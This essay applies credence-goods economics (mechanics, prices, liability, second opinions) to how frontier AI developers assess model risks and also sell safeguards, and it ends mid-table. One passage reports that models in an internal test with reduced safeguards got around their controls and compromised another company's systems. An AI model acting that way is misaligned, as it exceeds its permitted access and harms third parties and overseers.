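# Separating risk diagnosis from the sale of safeguards in frontier AI safety evaluation

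## Who measures an AI system's dangers and who supplies the safeguards

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Two of the best known are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Before releasing a new model, these companies test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might escape its operators' control. They then decide how much protection the model needs, build most of that protection themselves, and publish a report on the results. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer security products that run on their own models. The same company can therefore create a danger, know more than anyone else about its size, and sell a remedy for it.

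Economists have long studied sellers in this position, mostly mechanics, doctors and taxi drivers. The central concept in this work is the credence good, a term that goes back to a 1973 paper by Darby and Karni.

### The mechanic and the leaking car

A credence good is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, often even after the purchase. For example, a car may leak coolant because of a faulty gasket, which is cheap to replace, or a faulty cooler, which is expensive. Identifying the fault is the diagnosis, and the repair is the treatment. A driver who doesn't understand engines pays for both and learns only whether the leak has stopped.

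*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses the same two car parts to illustrate several ways a mechanic can abuse this advantage. Undertreatment means supplying too little to solve the problem, as when the car needs a new cooler but the mechanic changes only the gasket, and the leak returns after a few days. Overtreatment means supplying more than the problem requires, such as a new cooler when a new gasket would have been enough. Overcharging means billing for more than was supplied, as when the mechanic fits a gasket and charges for a cooler. Undertreatment and overtreatment both waste resources. Overcharging at first only moves money from the driver to the mechanic, but it does wider damage if drivers who fear it seek several opinions, put off repairs or avoid garages.

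Drivers can detect undertreatment more easily than overtreatment, because an undertreated car leaks again, while an overtreated car runs as well as it would after an honest repair. Mechanics don't necessarily cheat, and under certain conditions on prices, liability and what the driver can observe, the market alone removes their incentive to do so.

### From test to release

For AI, diagnosis means measuring and reporting a system's dangers. Treatment means supplying safeguards, which include misuse filters, restricted access, monitoring, defensive security products and anything else that lowers the risk. At present, the same company usually does both jobs, though this arrangement isn't inevitable.

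Measuring an AI system's dangers begins with capability tests, in which staff give the model tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity, such as finding and exploiting flaws in real software, and score the results. Some tests use a version of the model without safeguards to show what it can do unrestricted. Developers do most of this testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that the company's own staff ran most of the evaluations, while outside evaluators tested some versions and contributed to the risk judgement. Outside evaluators' access depends on their agreement with the developer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers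 worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors' access was narrow and excluded the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them.

Next, the developer compares the results with thresholds it wrote itself, which describe abilities that call for stronger protection. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The top tier for hacking in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

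Deciding whether a model has reached a danger threshold requires judgement. OpenAI describes its tests as proxies. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. A single round of testing gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, since better tools or prompting may draw out more later. Staff therefore add other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model, and reach what the company calls a "holistic judgment". OpenAI has sometimes treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it could not rule that out. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above one biological threshold and below the next "with some uncertainty". Outsiders receive the developer's conclusion and whatever supporting results it publishes.

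The risk assessment shapes the choice of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and the company's own rules then required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* outlines different safeguards for each stage, with sealed-off computing environments during research, close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse once the public has it. Anthropic lists filters that screen for dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, payments to people who find ways around the filters, and security controls against theft of the model. The developer's own staff do most of this work and most of the checking. Users can tell a filter is there when it blocks a request, but they have no comparable view of the monitoring or of the reasoning behind either.

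The developer then decides whether to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's staff write a report on how well the safeguards work, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, along with the report on the model's capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment plans that depend on it. They must share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in the company's governance. Those two bodies must approve the assessment only when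 the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway.

The last step is publication, usually of a system card. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defines a system card as a technical report on how a developer built, evaluated and deployed a system, including its capabilities, safety tests, limitations and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a broader Risk Report every three to six months. In-house experts draft it, at least 200 employees can read the full text, and the public gets a redacted version with notice of each redaction.

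An outside reviewer must see the nearly complete Risk Report only if the trust requests this, or if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The company itself decides whether a model is that capable. OpenAI uses even looser wording, saying that it "may" seek outside opinions on the risks or the safeguards.

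*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent inspection of AI companies, describes this sort of thing as companies "checking their own homework". The phrase is a little unfair, since the companies admit a lot of uncertainty in these documents. But the people who admitted it also made the judgements, and outsiders have few ways to find out whether they left anything out.

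### Who pays, who gets hurt, who can check

Whether a false diagnosis of an AI system's dangers is profitable depends on who pays for the safeguards. That money can come from several sources.

**The developer pays for safeguards on its own model.** This is the ordinary case, which the steps above describe. The developer has to build filters and monitoring, launch later, and annoy customers whose requests the filters refuse. The harm from a bad diagnosis falls largely on other people, including many who never used the model. A developer may lose customers or face lawsuits after a disaster, but a victim of a cyberattack loses more. In the garage comparison, the developer is like a taxi company whose own mechanic decides whether the brakes will last another month, since the company pays for new brakes but passengers may be hurt if the old ones fail.

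Only the developer can check the diagnosis in full, because only it has the model, the test records and the staff who ran the tests. Others depend on the access it grants. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest because a developer pursues speed and market position while also deciding when its own system is too risky to release. They say safety teams can be pressured to narrow their tests or sign off early, and that even when outsiders get access, the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

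**The developer sells safeguards or defensive products to customers exposed to AI risk.** The customer pays, so protection becomes a source of revenue for the developer instead of a cost. Anthropic offers Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs. It runs on Mythos 5.1, whose system card describes the model's hacking abilities as the strongest of any model Anthropic had released. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a cybersecurity agent, GPT-6 Cyber, among the company's products. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* warns that AI can help attackers steal credentials and exploit flaws, and urges governments to provide defenders with advanced AI.

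A vendor's warning can be true. The same policy paper describes how OpenAI's own models, during an internal test with reduced safeguards, got around their controls and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. This real break-in is good evidence that the danger exists, but much weaker evidence of how much protection a particular bank or hospital should buy.

If the protection is too weak, the customer and the people whose data the customer holds suffer, and if it is excessive, the customer pays for the excess. The customer can check some of the seller's claims more easily than in the ordinary case, because a competent programmer can confirm that a weakness reported by the scanner exists and that the repair closes it. But the customer cannot readily confirm the larger diagnosis behind the sale, which is how likely an attacker with AI would have been to find and use that weakness.

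**An outside firm tests models and also sells protection.** The client may be the developer or a company that builds its own service on the developer's model. The client pays for the test and, if the result is worrying, may also buy a filter or monitoring system from the same firm. A developer can check the diagnosis by repeating the tests on its own model. Checking is harder for a company that only rents access, and its users and the wider public can hardly check, though they bear much of the harm if the firm is wrong.

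Existing ideas about independence only partly address this arrangement. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of commercial influence, disclose their financial relationships and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A firm that earns more when it finds more danger would struggle to meet the requirement on commercial influence. Anthropic rules out reviewers with conflicts of interest regarding the company, and its listed minimum conditions cover financial stakes in Anthropic and close personal ties to its staff. It also wants reviewers who do not depend entirely on AI developers for their income. These conditions mainly guard against reviewers who are too eager to please the developer. The listed conditions do not mention reviewers who may be tempted to exaggerate danger because they sell safeguards, though the general bar on conflicts might cover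 them.

### A quiet year proves little

If a developer fits a new model with a filter against biological misuse and a year passes without an attack, the filter may have stopped one, the model may never have been capable enough to help with one, or nobody may have tried. The public sees the same outcome in each case, so it cannot tell whether the filter was necessary. Car owners have the same problem when a mechanic installs a more expensive part than the car needs, because the car runs as smoothly as it would have with the cheaper one.

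A disaster would reveal more about whether a model's safeguards were adequate, but investigators would have to trace it back to the model. Nobody would choose to find out this way, because the harm could be very great. OpenAI, for example, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage among severe harms.

Excessive safeguards also do harm, though it is smaller and more scattered. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's filters against hacking and acknowledged that they would continue to block some harmless requests. A programmer whose request is refused cannot tell whether the filter is being prudent or excessive. A developer can also do the equivalent of overcharging by claiming credit for stronger protection than it has supplied. Brundage and colleagues worry that careful developers will spend more on safety while less careful ones spend less and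 make similar claims.

The AI case differs from the mechanic example in two ways. First, the textbook mechanic knows exactly what is wrong with the car, while an AI developer knows more than its customers but is often guessing too. A safeguard that later turns out to have been too weak or too strong is therefore not proof of dishonesty. Second, the driver chooses the garage, pays the bill and lives with the result, while in AI these roles can fall to three different parties, so the people with the most to lose may not be customers who can refuse to buy.

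Even Anthropic writes that it would probably be best, ultimately, for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. Whether that would help depends on who pays the third parties and what they can see. The first question is therefore what economic theory and evidence predict when the same party measures a danger and supplies the protection against it. The second is which remedies from other expert markets (separate evaluators, second opinions, licensed verification, liability or insurance) carry over to AI, and under what conditions.

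## The basic model: one expert who diagnoses and treats

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) began the theory of sellers who both diagnose and treat. It added credence goods to an older classification of goods that buyers judge by inspection (clothes) or by use (wine). In this account, a firm that prescribes unnecessary work earns more from customers who agree to it but loses customers who grow suspicious and go elsewhere. The firm increases fraud until a little more would, on average, add nothing to its profit, so some fraud survives free competition. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) note in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that the amount depends on factors such as idle capacity, regulation and reputation.

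Later models reached contradictory results from seemingly similar assumptions, with some predicting fraud and others complete honesty. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) showed that one simple model could reproduce most of these results, and set out exactly when prices alone keep an expert honest.

### One leak, two possible repairs

The leaking car from the previous section illustrates the model. A faulty gasket is the minor fault and a faulty cooler is the major one. The two faults are equally likely. A new gasket costs the mechanic 2 and a new cooler costs 6, labour included. A new cooler stops the leak in either case, but a new gasket stops it only if the fault is minor. A repaired car is worth 10 to the driver and a leaking one is worth nothing. The driver knows all these numbers and is unsure only about which fault the car has.

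In this example, the value of a cure is v = 10, the cheap treatment costs c = 2, the expensive treatment costs C = 6, and the probability of a major problem is h = 1/2. The full model also includes a cost of diagnosis, which is set to zero here.

Events happen in this order:

1. The mechanic posts a price for each repair.
2. The driver reads the prices and decides whether to come in.
3. The mechanic diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair.
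4. The driver accepts or refuses.
5. The mechanic carries out a repair and charges for one.

An honest mechanic spends an average of 4 per car on a repair worth 10, which leaves a surplus of 6 for the mechanic and the customer to divide. Dishonesty reduces that surplus whenever it leads the mechanic to install the wrong part.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's honesty result has three requirements. First, buyers must have the same odds of a major problem and value a cure equally. Second, both sides must be committed, so the driver accepts whatever the mechanic recommends and the mechanic does the work at the posted price, even at a loss. This removes step 4. Third, there must be either liability, which prevents the mechanic from handing back a car that still leaks, or verifiability. If the work is verifiable, the mechanic cannot fit a gasket and charge for a cooler, because the driver can see which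 part went in, though not whether the car needed it.

### Equal mark-ups when the driver can see the part

With verifiability alone, the mechanic can still fit the wrong part, and will fit whichever part has the larger mark-up (price minus cost). The driver can predict which part that will be from the price list before coming in. The table shows the outcome for three such lists, and for a single price under the liability condition.

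| Gasket / cooler price | Condition | Mark-ups | What the mechanic fits | Mechanic's average profit | Driver's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 9 | Verifiability | 3 and 3 | The part the car needs | 3 | 3 |
| 4 / 9 | Verifiability | 2 and 3 | Always a cooler | 3 | 1 |
| 6 / 8 | Verifiability | 4 and 2 | Always a gasket | 4 | −1 |
| 7 / 7 | Liability | 5 and 1 | The part the car needs | 3 | 3 |

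When the two parts are priced at 5 and 9, the mechanic makes a profit of 3 on either one and has no reason to lie about which the car needs. The driver pays 7 on average for a repair worth 10.

Cutting the gasket price to 4 makes the cooler the more profitable part, so every car gets one. The driver now always pays 9 and gains only 1. The missing 2 is wasted because half the cars receive a part that costs 4 more than the one they needed. In general, the loss from overtreatment is (1 − h)(C − c).

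At prices of 6 and 8, the mechanic makes more profit on the gasket, so every car gets a gasket and half of the cars keep leaking. The driver pays 6 for an even chance at a repair worth 10, an average loss of 1. Undertreatment reduces total surplus by h(v − (C − c)), which is 3 here. A driver who anticipates an average loss of 1 stays home, so the mechanic earns nothing instead of the profit of 4 shown in the table.

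The mechanic therefore has a selfish reason to post equal mark-ups. If there is only one garage in town, its best honest prices are 8 for a gasket and 12 for a cooler. The driver then pays 10 on average, the full value of the cure, and the garage earns 6. If its prices led it to fit a cooler every time, it could charge at most 10 and would earn 4. If they led it to fit a gasket every time, it could charge at most 5, because the gasket works half the time, and would earn 3. The garage earns less in both cases because it captures the whole surplus, so any waste reduces its own profit.

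Competition leads to the same result. A garage charging 4 and 9 could switch to 7 and 11, leave its customers just as well off, and earn 5 per car instead of 3. Rivals can see this too, and they undercut one another until prices fall to cost, at 2 and 6, and drivers keep the entire surplus.

This solution has weak points in practice. Equal mark-ups only make the mechanic indifferent between the two repairs. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that an indifferent expert does the right thing, and point out that slight guilt would have the same effect. They also assume that buyers know the expert's costs, which they call "a very strong assumption". In *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, Li, Ouyang and Zhang study an expert whose cost of fixing a major problem may be high or low. The liability condition alone leaves some major problems unsolved. Adding verifiability gets more of them solved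 and improves welfare overall, though it causes some overtreatment.

The model also assumes a perfect diagnosis. Liu, Rasch and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services*. In the example, a mechanic who identifies the fault correctly 60% of the time and acts on each diagnosis creates an average surplus of 4, the same as fitting a cooler to every car without looking. Below 60%, drivers do better if the mechanic ignores the diagnosis. Liu and colleagues find that when buyers cannot tell good diagnosticians from bad ones, the outcome can still be efficient, but weak experts may also rely too much on their diagnoses, and strong ones may ignore theirs and treat everybody alike.

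Some real experts come close to charging equal mark-ups. Many garages set a standard time for each job and charge the same hourly rate for all of them, and travel agents earn similar margins on whatever they book. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer acknowledge that everyday experience doesn't fit the theory well. People suspect garages of selling them an engine when a fuse would do, even when they can see the new engine and can refuse to pay if the car doesn't run. To remove the temptation, an idle garage would have to earn as much on the fuse as on the engine, and customers would find that mark-up on a fuse outrageous. A busy garage has an easier problem because each hour spent on an unnecessary engine is an hour taken from another paying customer. It only has to earn the same profit per hour on every job, so it can earn more in total on an engine than on a fuse. For now, Dulleck and Kerschbamer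 advise choosing an expert with a long queue.

### One price when the mechanic must cure the car

Now suppose the driver cannot see the part, but the liability condition holds, so the car always leaves without a leak. If the posted prices are 5 and 9, the mechanic will overcharge by claiming that every car needs a cooler, charging 9, and fitting the cheapest part that works. Nobody gets an unnecessary cooler, because fitting one would cost the mechanic 4 more without increasing the payment.

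Drivers expect this, so they ignore the lower price, which they will never be charged, and compare garages by the higher one. In effect, each garage has only one price. At a uniform price of 7, the mechanic earns 5 on a gasket and 1 on a cooler, or 3 on average, and the driver gains 3. The mechanic gains nothing by lying about the fault, because the bill is the same either way. A garage with no competitors would set the uniform price at 10, the full value of the repair to the driver, and competition would bring it down to 4, the average cost of an honest repair.

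Under a uniform price, drivers whose cars have minor faults subsidise those whose cars have major ones, as in insurance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see something similar in American health maintenance organisations, which provide members with care for a fixed fee. The subsidy depends on drivers being committed to the garage that diagnoses the fault. If they could easily take the diagnosis elsewhere, a rival could offer gaskets alone at a lower price and leave the first garage with the expensive cases. Models of second opinions start from the possibility that drivers can go elsewhere.

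When verifiability and the liability condition both hold, prices of 6 and 8 lead to honest treatment. The mechanic would still prefer to fit a gasket, but cannot do so when the car needs a cooler, and fitting an unnecessary cooler would earn 2 instead of 4. Honest treatment then requires only that the mark-up on the cheap treatment be at least as large as the mark-up on the expensive one. Taxi fares roughly follow this pattern. The passenger can read the meter and pays on arrival, and the fixed part of the fare makes several short trips more attractive to the driver than one long detour.

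If neither condition holds, the mechanic always fits a gasket and charges for a cooler. Half the cars keep leaking, so a visit is worth only 5 to the driver, who will pay no more than that, and the surplus falls from 6 to 3. If a cure were worth less than 4, drivers would not pay enough to cover the cost of the gasket, and the market would disappear.

### Drivers who are not alike

Real buyers differ, and a seller without competitors can exploit the differences. Suppose half the cars in town are old, with a three-in-four chance of a major fault, and half are newer, with a one-in-four chance. Drivers know which kind they have, but the mechanic doesn't. Drivers can see the part, and there is no liability.

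With a single honest price list, the garage can keep every customer by charging 7 and 11, which earns 5 per car. It can earn more by offering a choice between an honest diagnosis, with prices of 9 and 13, and a new cooler for 10 without a diagnosis. Owners of newer cars would pay 10 on average with the diagnosis, the same as the cooler's price, so they are willing to choose it, and a tiny discount would make them prefer it. Owners of old cars would pay 12 on average with the diagnosis, so they buy the cooler. The garage now earns 7 on newer cars and 4 on old ones, or 5.5 on average, and a quarter of the old cars get a cooler they didn't need.

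This is a small version of a general result in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, where a monopolist sells good advice to low-risk buyers and sells high-risk buyers the expensive treatment whether or not they need it. If buyers differ in how much they value a cure instead of in their risk, the distortion is undertreatment rather than overtreatment. Both distortions disappear when sellers compete on price.

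Fong (2005), in *When Do Experts Cheat and Whom Do They Target?*, argues that an expert who can see that customers differ may defraud some of them as a substitute for charging them different prices. The targets include customers who value a cure highly and those who are expensive to treat. Fong adds that selective cheating may discourage customers from giving the expert useful information about their problem, which makes the service worse.

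### When the driver can say no

Honesty is the more profitable choice for the single garage only if drivers are committed to buying. Its best honest prices were 8 and 12, but a driver who is free to leave will not pay 12 for a cure worth 10. When drivers can refuse, the highest equal mark-up prices they will accept are 6 and 10, which earn the garage 4. Selling every driver a cooler for 10 also earns 4, so honesty is no longer more profitable.

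The outcome is worse when minor faults are more common. If four faults in five are minor, the garage can set prices that make the gasket more profitable, sell one to every driver for 8, and earn 6. Drivers accept because a gasket that works four times in five is worth 8 to them. Prices that lead the garage to diagnose honestly would still earn it only 4, so it sells everyone a gasket and one car in five leaves with its leak unrepaired.

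Dulleck and Kerschbamer concluded that equal mark-ups persist even when buyers can refuse treatment, as long as the treatment is verifiable. That holds in this example under competition, because drivers have no reason to refuse prices of 2 and 6. But Fong, Liu and Wright (2014) concluded in *On the role of verifiability and commitment in credence goods markets* that with a single expert who isn't liable for the outcome, there are equilibria in which the expert gives fraudulent advice and treats buyers inefficiently, whatever the numbers. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer later acknowledged the problem in their review, so the original claim appears to have been too strong.

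The liability condition can do better here. If four in five faults are minor, the garage would charge everyone 10 and cure every car at an average cost of 2.8. That creates a surplus of 7.2, compared with 6 when every car gets a gasket. Fong and colleagues find that liability does better than verifiability when the problem with the larger gain from a cure is also much more common. In other cases, verifiability can do better.

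Liability also runs into a problem, however, when the mechanic can refuse a job too. Fong's 2005 paper considers an expert who may turn a customer away after the diagnosis. Suppose a minor fault still costs the mechanic 2 to repair and a major one 6, but a cure is now worth 4 to the driver for a minor fault and 10 for a major one, and one fault in four is major. A cure is then worth 5.5 on average, so no driver will pay a uniform price above 5.5. But at that price the mechanic loses money on every major repair and will turn those cars away. Drivers know this too, so the uniform price breaks down.

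Instead, the mechanic posts prices of 4 for a minor repair and 10 for a major one, the full value of each, and tells the truth. Drivers always accept the minor repair but accept the major one only a quarter of the time. When the fault is minor, the mechanic earns 2 by being honest. Claiming a major fault would give a one-in-four chance of earning 8, which also averages 2. If drivers accepted the major repair more often, the mechanic would earn more by lying about minor faults.

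Although nobody lies in this market, three-quarters of the cars with major faults go unrepaired. The mechanic would also prefer to make a binding promise to repair every car for 5.5, which would earn 2.5 per car instead of 1.75. But the mechanic would want to break the promise whenever a car turned out to need a cooler.

### How honest experts can embolden dishonest ones

*Credence Goods Markets with Conscientious and Selfish Experts* (Liu, 2006) models whether a few honest experts would improve such a market. It adds a conscientious expert, who cares enough about solving the buyer's problem to treat a major one at a loss. The buyer doesn't know in advance whether the expert is conscientious or selfish.

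In the last example, suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the town's only mechanic is conscientious. A conscientious mechanic charges a single low price of about 4.33 and repairs everything, while a selfish one posts prices of 4 and 10 as before. Drivers can tell which type they face from the prices, and about a third of major faults get repaired, up from a quarter when the mechanic is certain to be selfish.

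If the chance that a mechanic is conscientious rises to one in five, drivers will pay up to 4.375 at a garage with a single price, because the mechanic might be conscientious and the fault might be major. This makes it worthwhile for a selfish mechanic to copy the conscientious one's price. The selfish mechanic then fits gaskets for 4.375, which is more than a minor repair is worth to the driver, and turns away every driver with a major fault. Only the conscientious mechanic still repairs major faults, so only a fifth of them get fixed, and the outcome is worse than if there were no conscientious mechanics.

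The damage occurs only when the chance of a conscientious mechanic is in a middle range. Once that chance exceeds one in four, drivers with major faults are better off than in a wholly selfish market. The result also assumes that experts settle on whichever arrangement is most profitable for them. The published version of the paper, *Credence Goods Markets With Conscientious And Selfish Experts* (2011), reports that conscientious experts can have this effect under competition too.

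Fong and colleagues find a similar effect in their own setting, where buyers can see the treatment and refuse it but the expert isn't liable. Their honest expert recommends the right treatment, whatever it pays. In the original car example, a cure is worth 10 and the odds are equal. If all mechanics are opportunists who fit gaskets to everything, a gasket is worth 5 to the driver and earns the garage 3, less than the 4 it could earn honestly. If three mechanics in four are honest, a driver who is told the car needs a gasket can be 80% sure that it will work and will pay 8 for it. An opportunist can charge the same and earn 6 by fitting gaskets to everything, because the honest majority makes the lie more believable.

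These theoretical possibilities depend on buyers being unable to check whom they are dealing with. Laboratory experiments with human subjects give a better idea of how much honesty there is to exploit.

### What liability cannot reach

Under the model's liability condition, an expert cannot supply an insufficient treatment. Real laws and warranties can only make the expert pay after something has gone wrong, which is a weaker constraint, particularly when good work sometimes fails.

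Suppose the garage charges the uniform price of 7 and refunds it if the leak comes back, but a new cooler cures a major fault only four times in five. On a car with a major fault, a mechanic who fits a gasket collects 7, spends 2 and refunds 7, for a loss of 2. A mechanic who fits a cooler collects 7, spends 6 and refunds 1.4 on average, for an average loss of 0.4. The refund therefore still deters undertreatment, but the mechanic loses money even on the right repair and will turn such cars away if free to do so. A somewhat higher price would solve this.

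The same refund leaves undertreatment more profitable if the driver can prove only half of the failures. The mechanic then makes 1.5 by fitting a gasket to a car that needs a cooler, but 0.3 by fitting the cooler. Liu and colleagues find that small fines for insufficient treatment work well when outsiders can verify whether the treatment succeeded. A large fine may lead good and bad diagnosticians to adopt different pricing strategies, which can help or hurt.

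A poor repair may hold for a while, so a useful warranty has to last. But the longer it lasts, the more likely the car is to break down for reasons that have nothing to do with the mechanic, which makes it harder to prove whether the mechanic is at fault. Dulleck and Kerschbamer add that a driver with full cover has little reason to look after the car.

Medicine has all of these difficulties in a worse form. Many illnesses have no sufficient treatment, and others respond only some of the time, so a patient who stays ill may still have had the right care. Some results are visible only to the patient. Courts can't measure pain, so a patient can deny an improvement to collect damages, and a doctor can claim one that never happened. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think a doctor's oath or conscience may work reasonably well as a substitute for liability, but they don't expect this of profit-seeking institutions.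 They suggest this may explain complaints that American health maintenance organisations, which keep whatever they save on treatment, often provide cheap care to patients who need something more expensive. Some of these organisations have also asked the government to relieve them of liability, sometimes successfully.

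## Models in which diagnosis is separated or repeated

A driver who cannot rely on prices or liability to keep a mechanic honest can have someone else diagnose the car, or can get a second diagnosis. Economists have modelled both remedies, and each can work, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### An inspector who sells no parts

Darby and Karni had already discussed separating diagnosis from repair in 1973. A mechanic who exaggerates a fault does so to sell the repair, so an inspector who earns nothing from repairs has no reason to exaggerate. The standard example is medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacists sell them. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, calls separation perhaps the simplest way to ensure honest service. Separation also restrains the repairer, who may fix only what the inspector has found.

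The drawback of separation is that two firms may cost more than one. Economists call it an economy of scope when one party can do both diagnosis and treatment more cheaply or better than two. Emons gives the example of a mechanic who has opened a transmission to find the fault. Repairing it on the spot is cheaper than closing it up and having another garage open it again. Dulleck and Kerschbamer think economies of scope are large in surgery and small in prescribing and preparing drugs, so separation works much better for drugs.

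In the leaking-car example, where a gasket costs 2 and a cooler costs 6, a garage that fits a cooler to every car wastes an average of 2 per car. A separate inspector who prevents this waste is worth having only if separating diagnosis from repair adds less than 2 per car in costs.

Separation also does nothing to make the inspector work hard. If a proper inspection takes time and effort, and nobody else can tell whether it took place, an inspector on a flat fee has no reason to lie but also no reason to inspect properly. In *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, Wolinsky (1993) warned that separation would raise new problems about the diagnostician's incentives. In *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis and Subjective Evaluation*, Bester and Dahm (2018) quote this warning and work out which payments would solve the problem.

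### Why a single garage may not look

Equal mark-ups kept the mechanic honest in the basic model, but here they give the mechanic no reason to pay for an inspection. At prices of 5 and 9, the mechanic earns 3 on either part, but only 2 after paying for an inspection, and so picks a part without inspecting. Bester and Dahm prove that equal mark-ups lead to an inspection only if it costs the expert nothing.

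Their model also lets the driver come back. If a gasket fails, the garage must fit a cooler in a second period. The driver can see which part the garage fits, but nobody else can verify whether the leak has stopped, so the bill can depend only on what the driver reports. The contract therefore sets one price for a cooler, one for a gasket that the driver says worked, and one for a gasket that the driver says failed. The price after a failure includes the cooler that follows.

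Suppose both sides value benefits and costs in the second period at half their immediate value. A late cure is then worth 5 to the driver, and a late cooler costs the garage the equivalent of 3. If an inspection always identifies the fault, inspecting every car creates an average surplus of 5, which is the cure's value of 10 minus 4 for the average repair and 1 for the inspection. The garage ought to inspect, because fitting a cooler to every car or trying a gasket first on every car creates an average surplus of only 4.

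Inspection costs the garage 1 on every car but changes which part it fits on only half of them. Inspecting is therefore at least as profitable as fitting coolers without inspecting only if the garage earns at least 2 more on a working gasket than on a cooler. It is at least as profitable as fitting gaskets without inspecting only if the garage earns at least 2 more on a cooler than on a failed gasket. To meet both conditions, the contract must let the garage earn at least 4 more on a working gasket than on a failed one.

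The late cooler already leaves the garage 3 worse off if the gasket fails. The remaining 1 has to come from the driver, who must pay 1 more after a success than after a failure. But then every driver whose car is fixed would falsely report a leak to save 1. No set of prices gets both the garage to inspect and the driver to tell the truth, so the best contract omits the inspection and loses 1 of surplus.

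When a repair is wrong, the garage pays for the extra cooler but the driver bears the delay. The only way to charge the garage for the delay is to give the driver a discount for complaining. In general, a single garage will inspect only if the inspection costs no more than h(1 − h)(2σ − 1)δC, where h is the probability of a major fault, σ is the chance that the inspection gives the right answer, δ is the value today of 1 in the second period, and C is the cost of a cooler. The limit in the example is 0.75, although an inspection would be worth having at any cost up to 2.

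If delay does no harm, a suitable contract gets the garage to inspect whenever it should. If the first treatment is the only chance, because the problem is urgent or the treatment is irreversible, the limit falls to zero and no contract of this kind will get a lone expert to pay for an investigation.

### Splitting the payment

Bester and Dahm's solution is to hire one expert for the inspection and another for the repair, and to pay both according to how the repair turns out. With the numbers above, their formula gives these payments:

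| What happens | Inspector receives | Garage receives | Driver pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector prescribes a cooler | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Inspector prescribes a gasket and the driver reports success | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Inspector prescribes a gasket and the driver reports failure | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The driver pays 10 in every case and gains nothing by misreporting. The inspector earns an average of 5 by inspecting the car, but only 4 by prescribing coolers or gaskets without inspecting it. The garage has no choice, since the contract obliges it to fit the prescribed part and the driver can see whether it does. It also receives the money that the inspector loses after a failure. If a single garage did both the diagnosis and the repair, that money would have to go back to the driver, who would then have a reason to complain about a good repair.

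These prices leave the driver with no gain, but the contract can lower all three of the inspector's payments by the same amount without changing anyone's incentives. Lowering them by 3 gives the driver a gain of 3 and leaves the inspector with 2. The inspector would then owe 3 whenever a gasket failed, so this version works only if the inspector can afford to pay.

The garage and the inspector must also be unable to collude. The garage makes a profit of 5 on every failed gasket, so if the two secretly pooled their earnings, they would make 6.5 per car by prescribing gaskets to everybody but only 5 by inspecting honestly. Bester and Dahm assume there are no such side payments, and acknowledge that experts who can hide them will behave like a single firm.

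The scheme also requires someone to be able to observe the outcome, and it is enough that the driver can. If a court could also verify it, separation would be unnecessary, because the contract could make a single garage bear the whole loss from a failed repair.

The calculation leaves out economies of scope, whose loss Bester and Dahm treat as a cost to weigh against the better incentives. They find that separation becomes more attractive as delay becomes more costly. They expect the result to hold with more than two possible treatments, but the payments would be harder to design because an inspector might investigate properly and then lie about only some of the findings. They also note that Pesendorfer and Wolinsky briefly considered separation in a different model and found that the market remained inefficient.

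### Trying a second garage

Suppose instead that each garage still diagnoses and repairs, but drivers can take their cars elsewhere. Sülzle and Wambach (2005), in *Insurance in a Market for Credence Goods*, show that otherwise identical markets can then have very different amounts of fraud. As Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe the model, drivers cannot see which part they get, garages must repair every fault, and prices are fixed. A garage can therefore cheat only by calling a minor fault major and overcharging for it.

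For example, suppose the prices are again 5 and 9, diagnosis costs the garage nothing, and a second visit costs the driver 0.6 in time and trouble. Drivers make at most two visits. The market can then settle into any of three equilibria, where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

| Equilibrium | Minor faults that garages call major | Drivers who seek a second opinion after a major diagnosis | Driver's average cost, including second visits |
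|---|---|---|---|
| Low fraud | 25% | 67% | 7.5 |
| High fraud | 60% | 87% | 8.2 |
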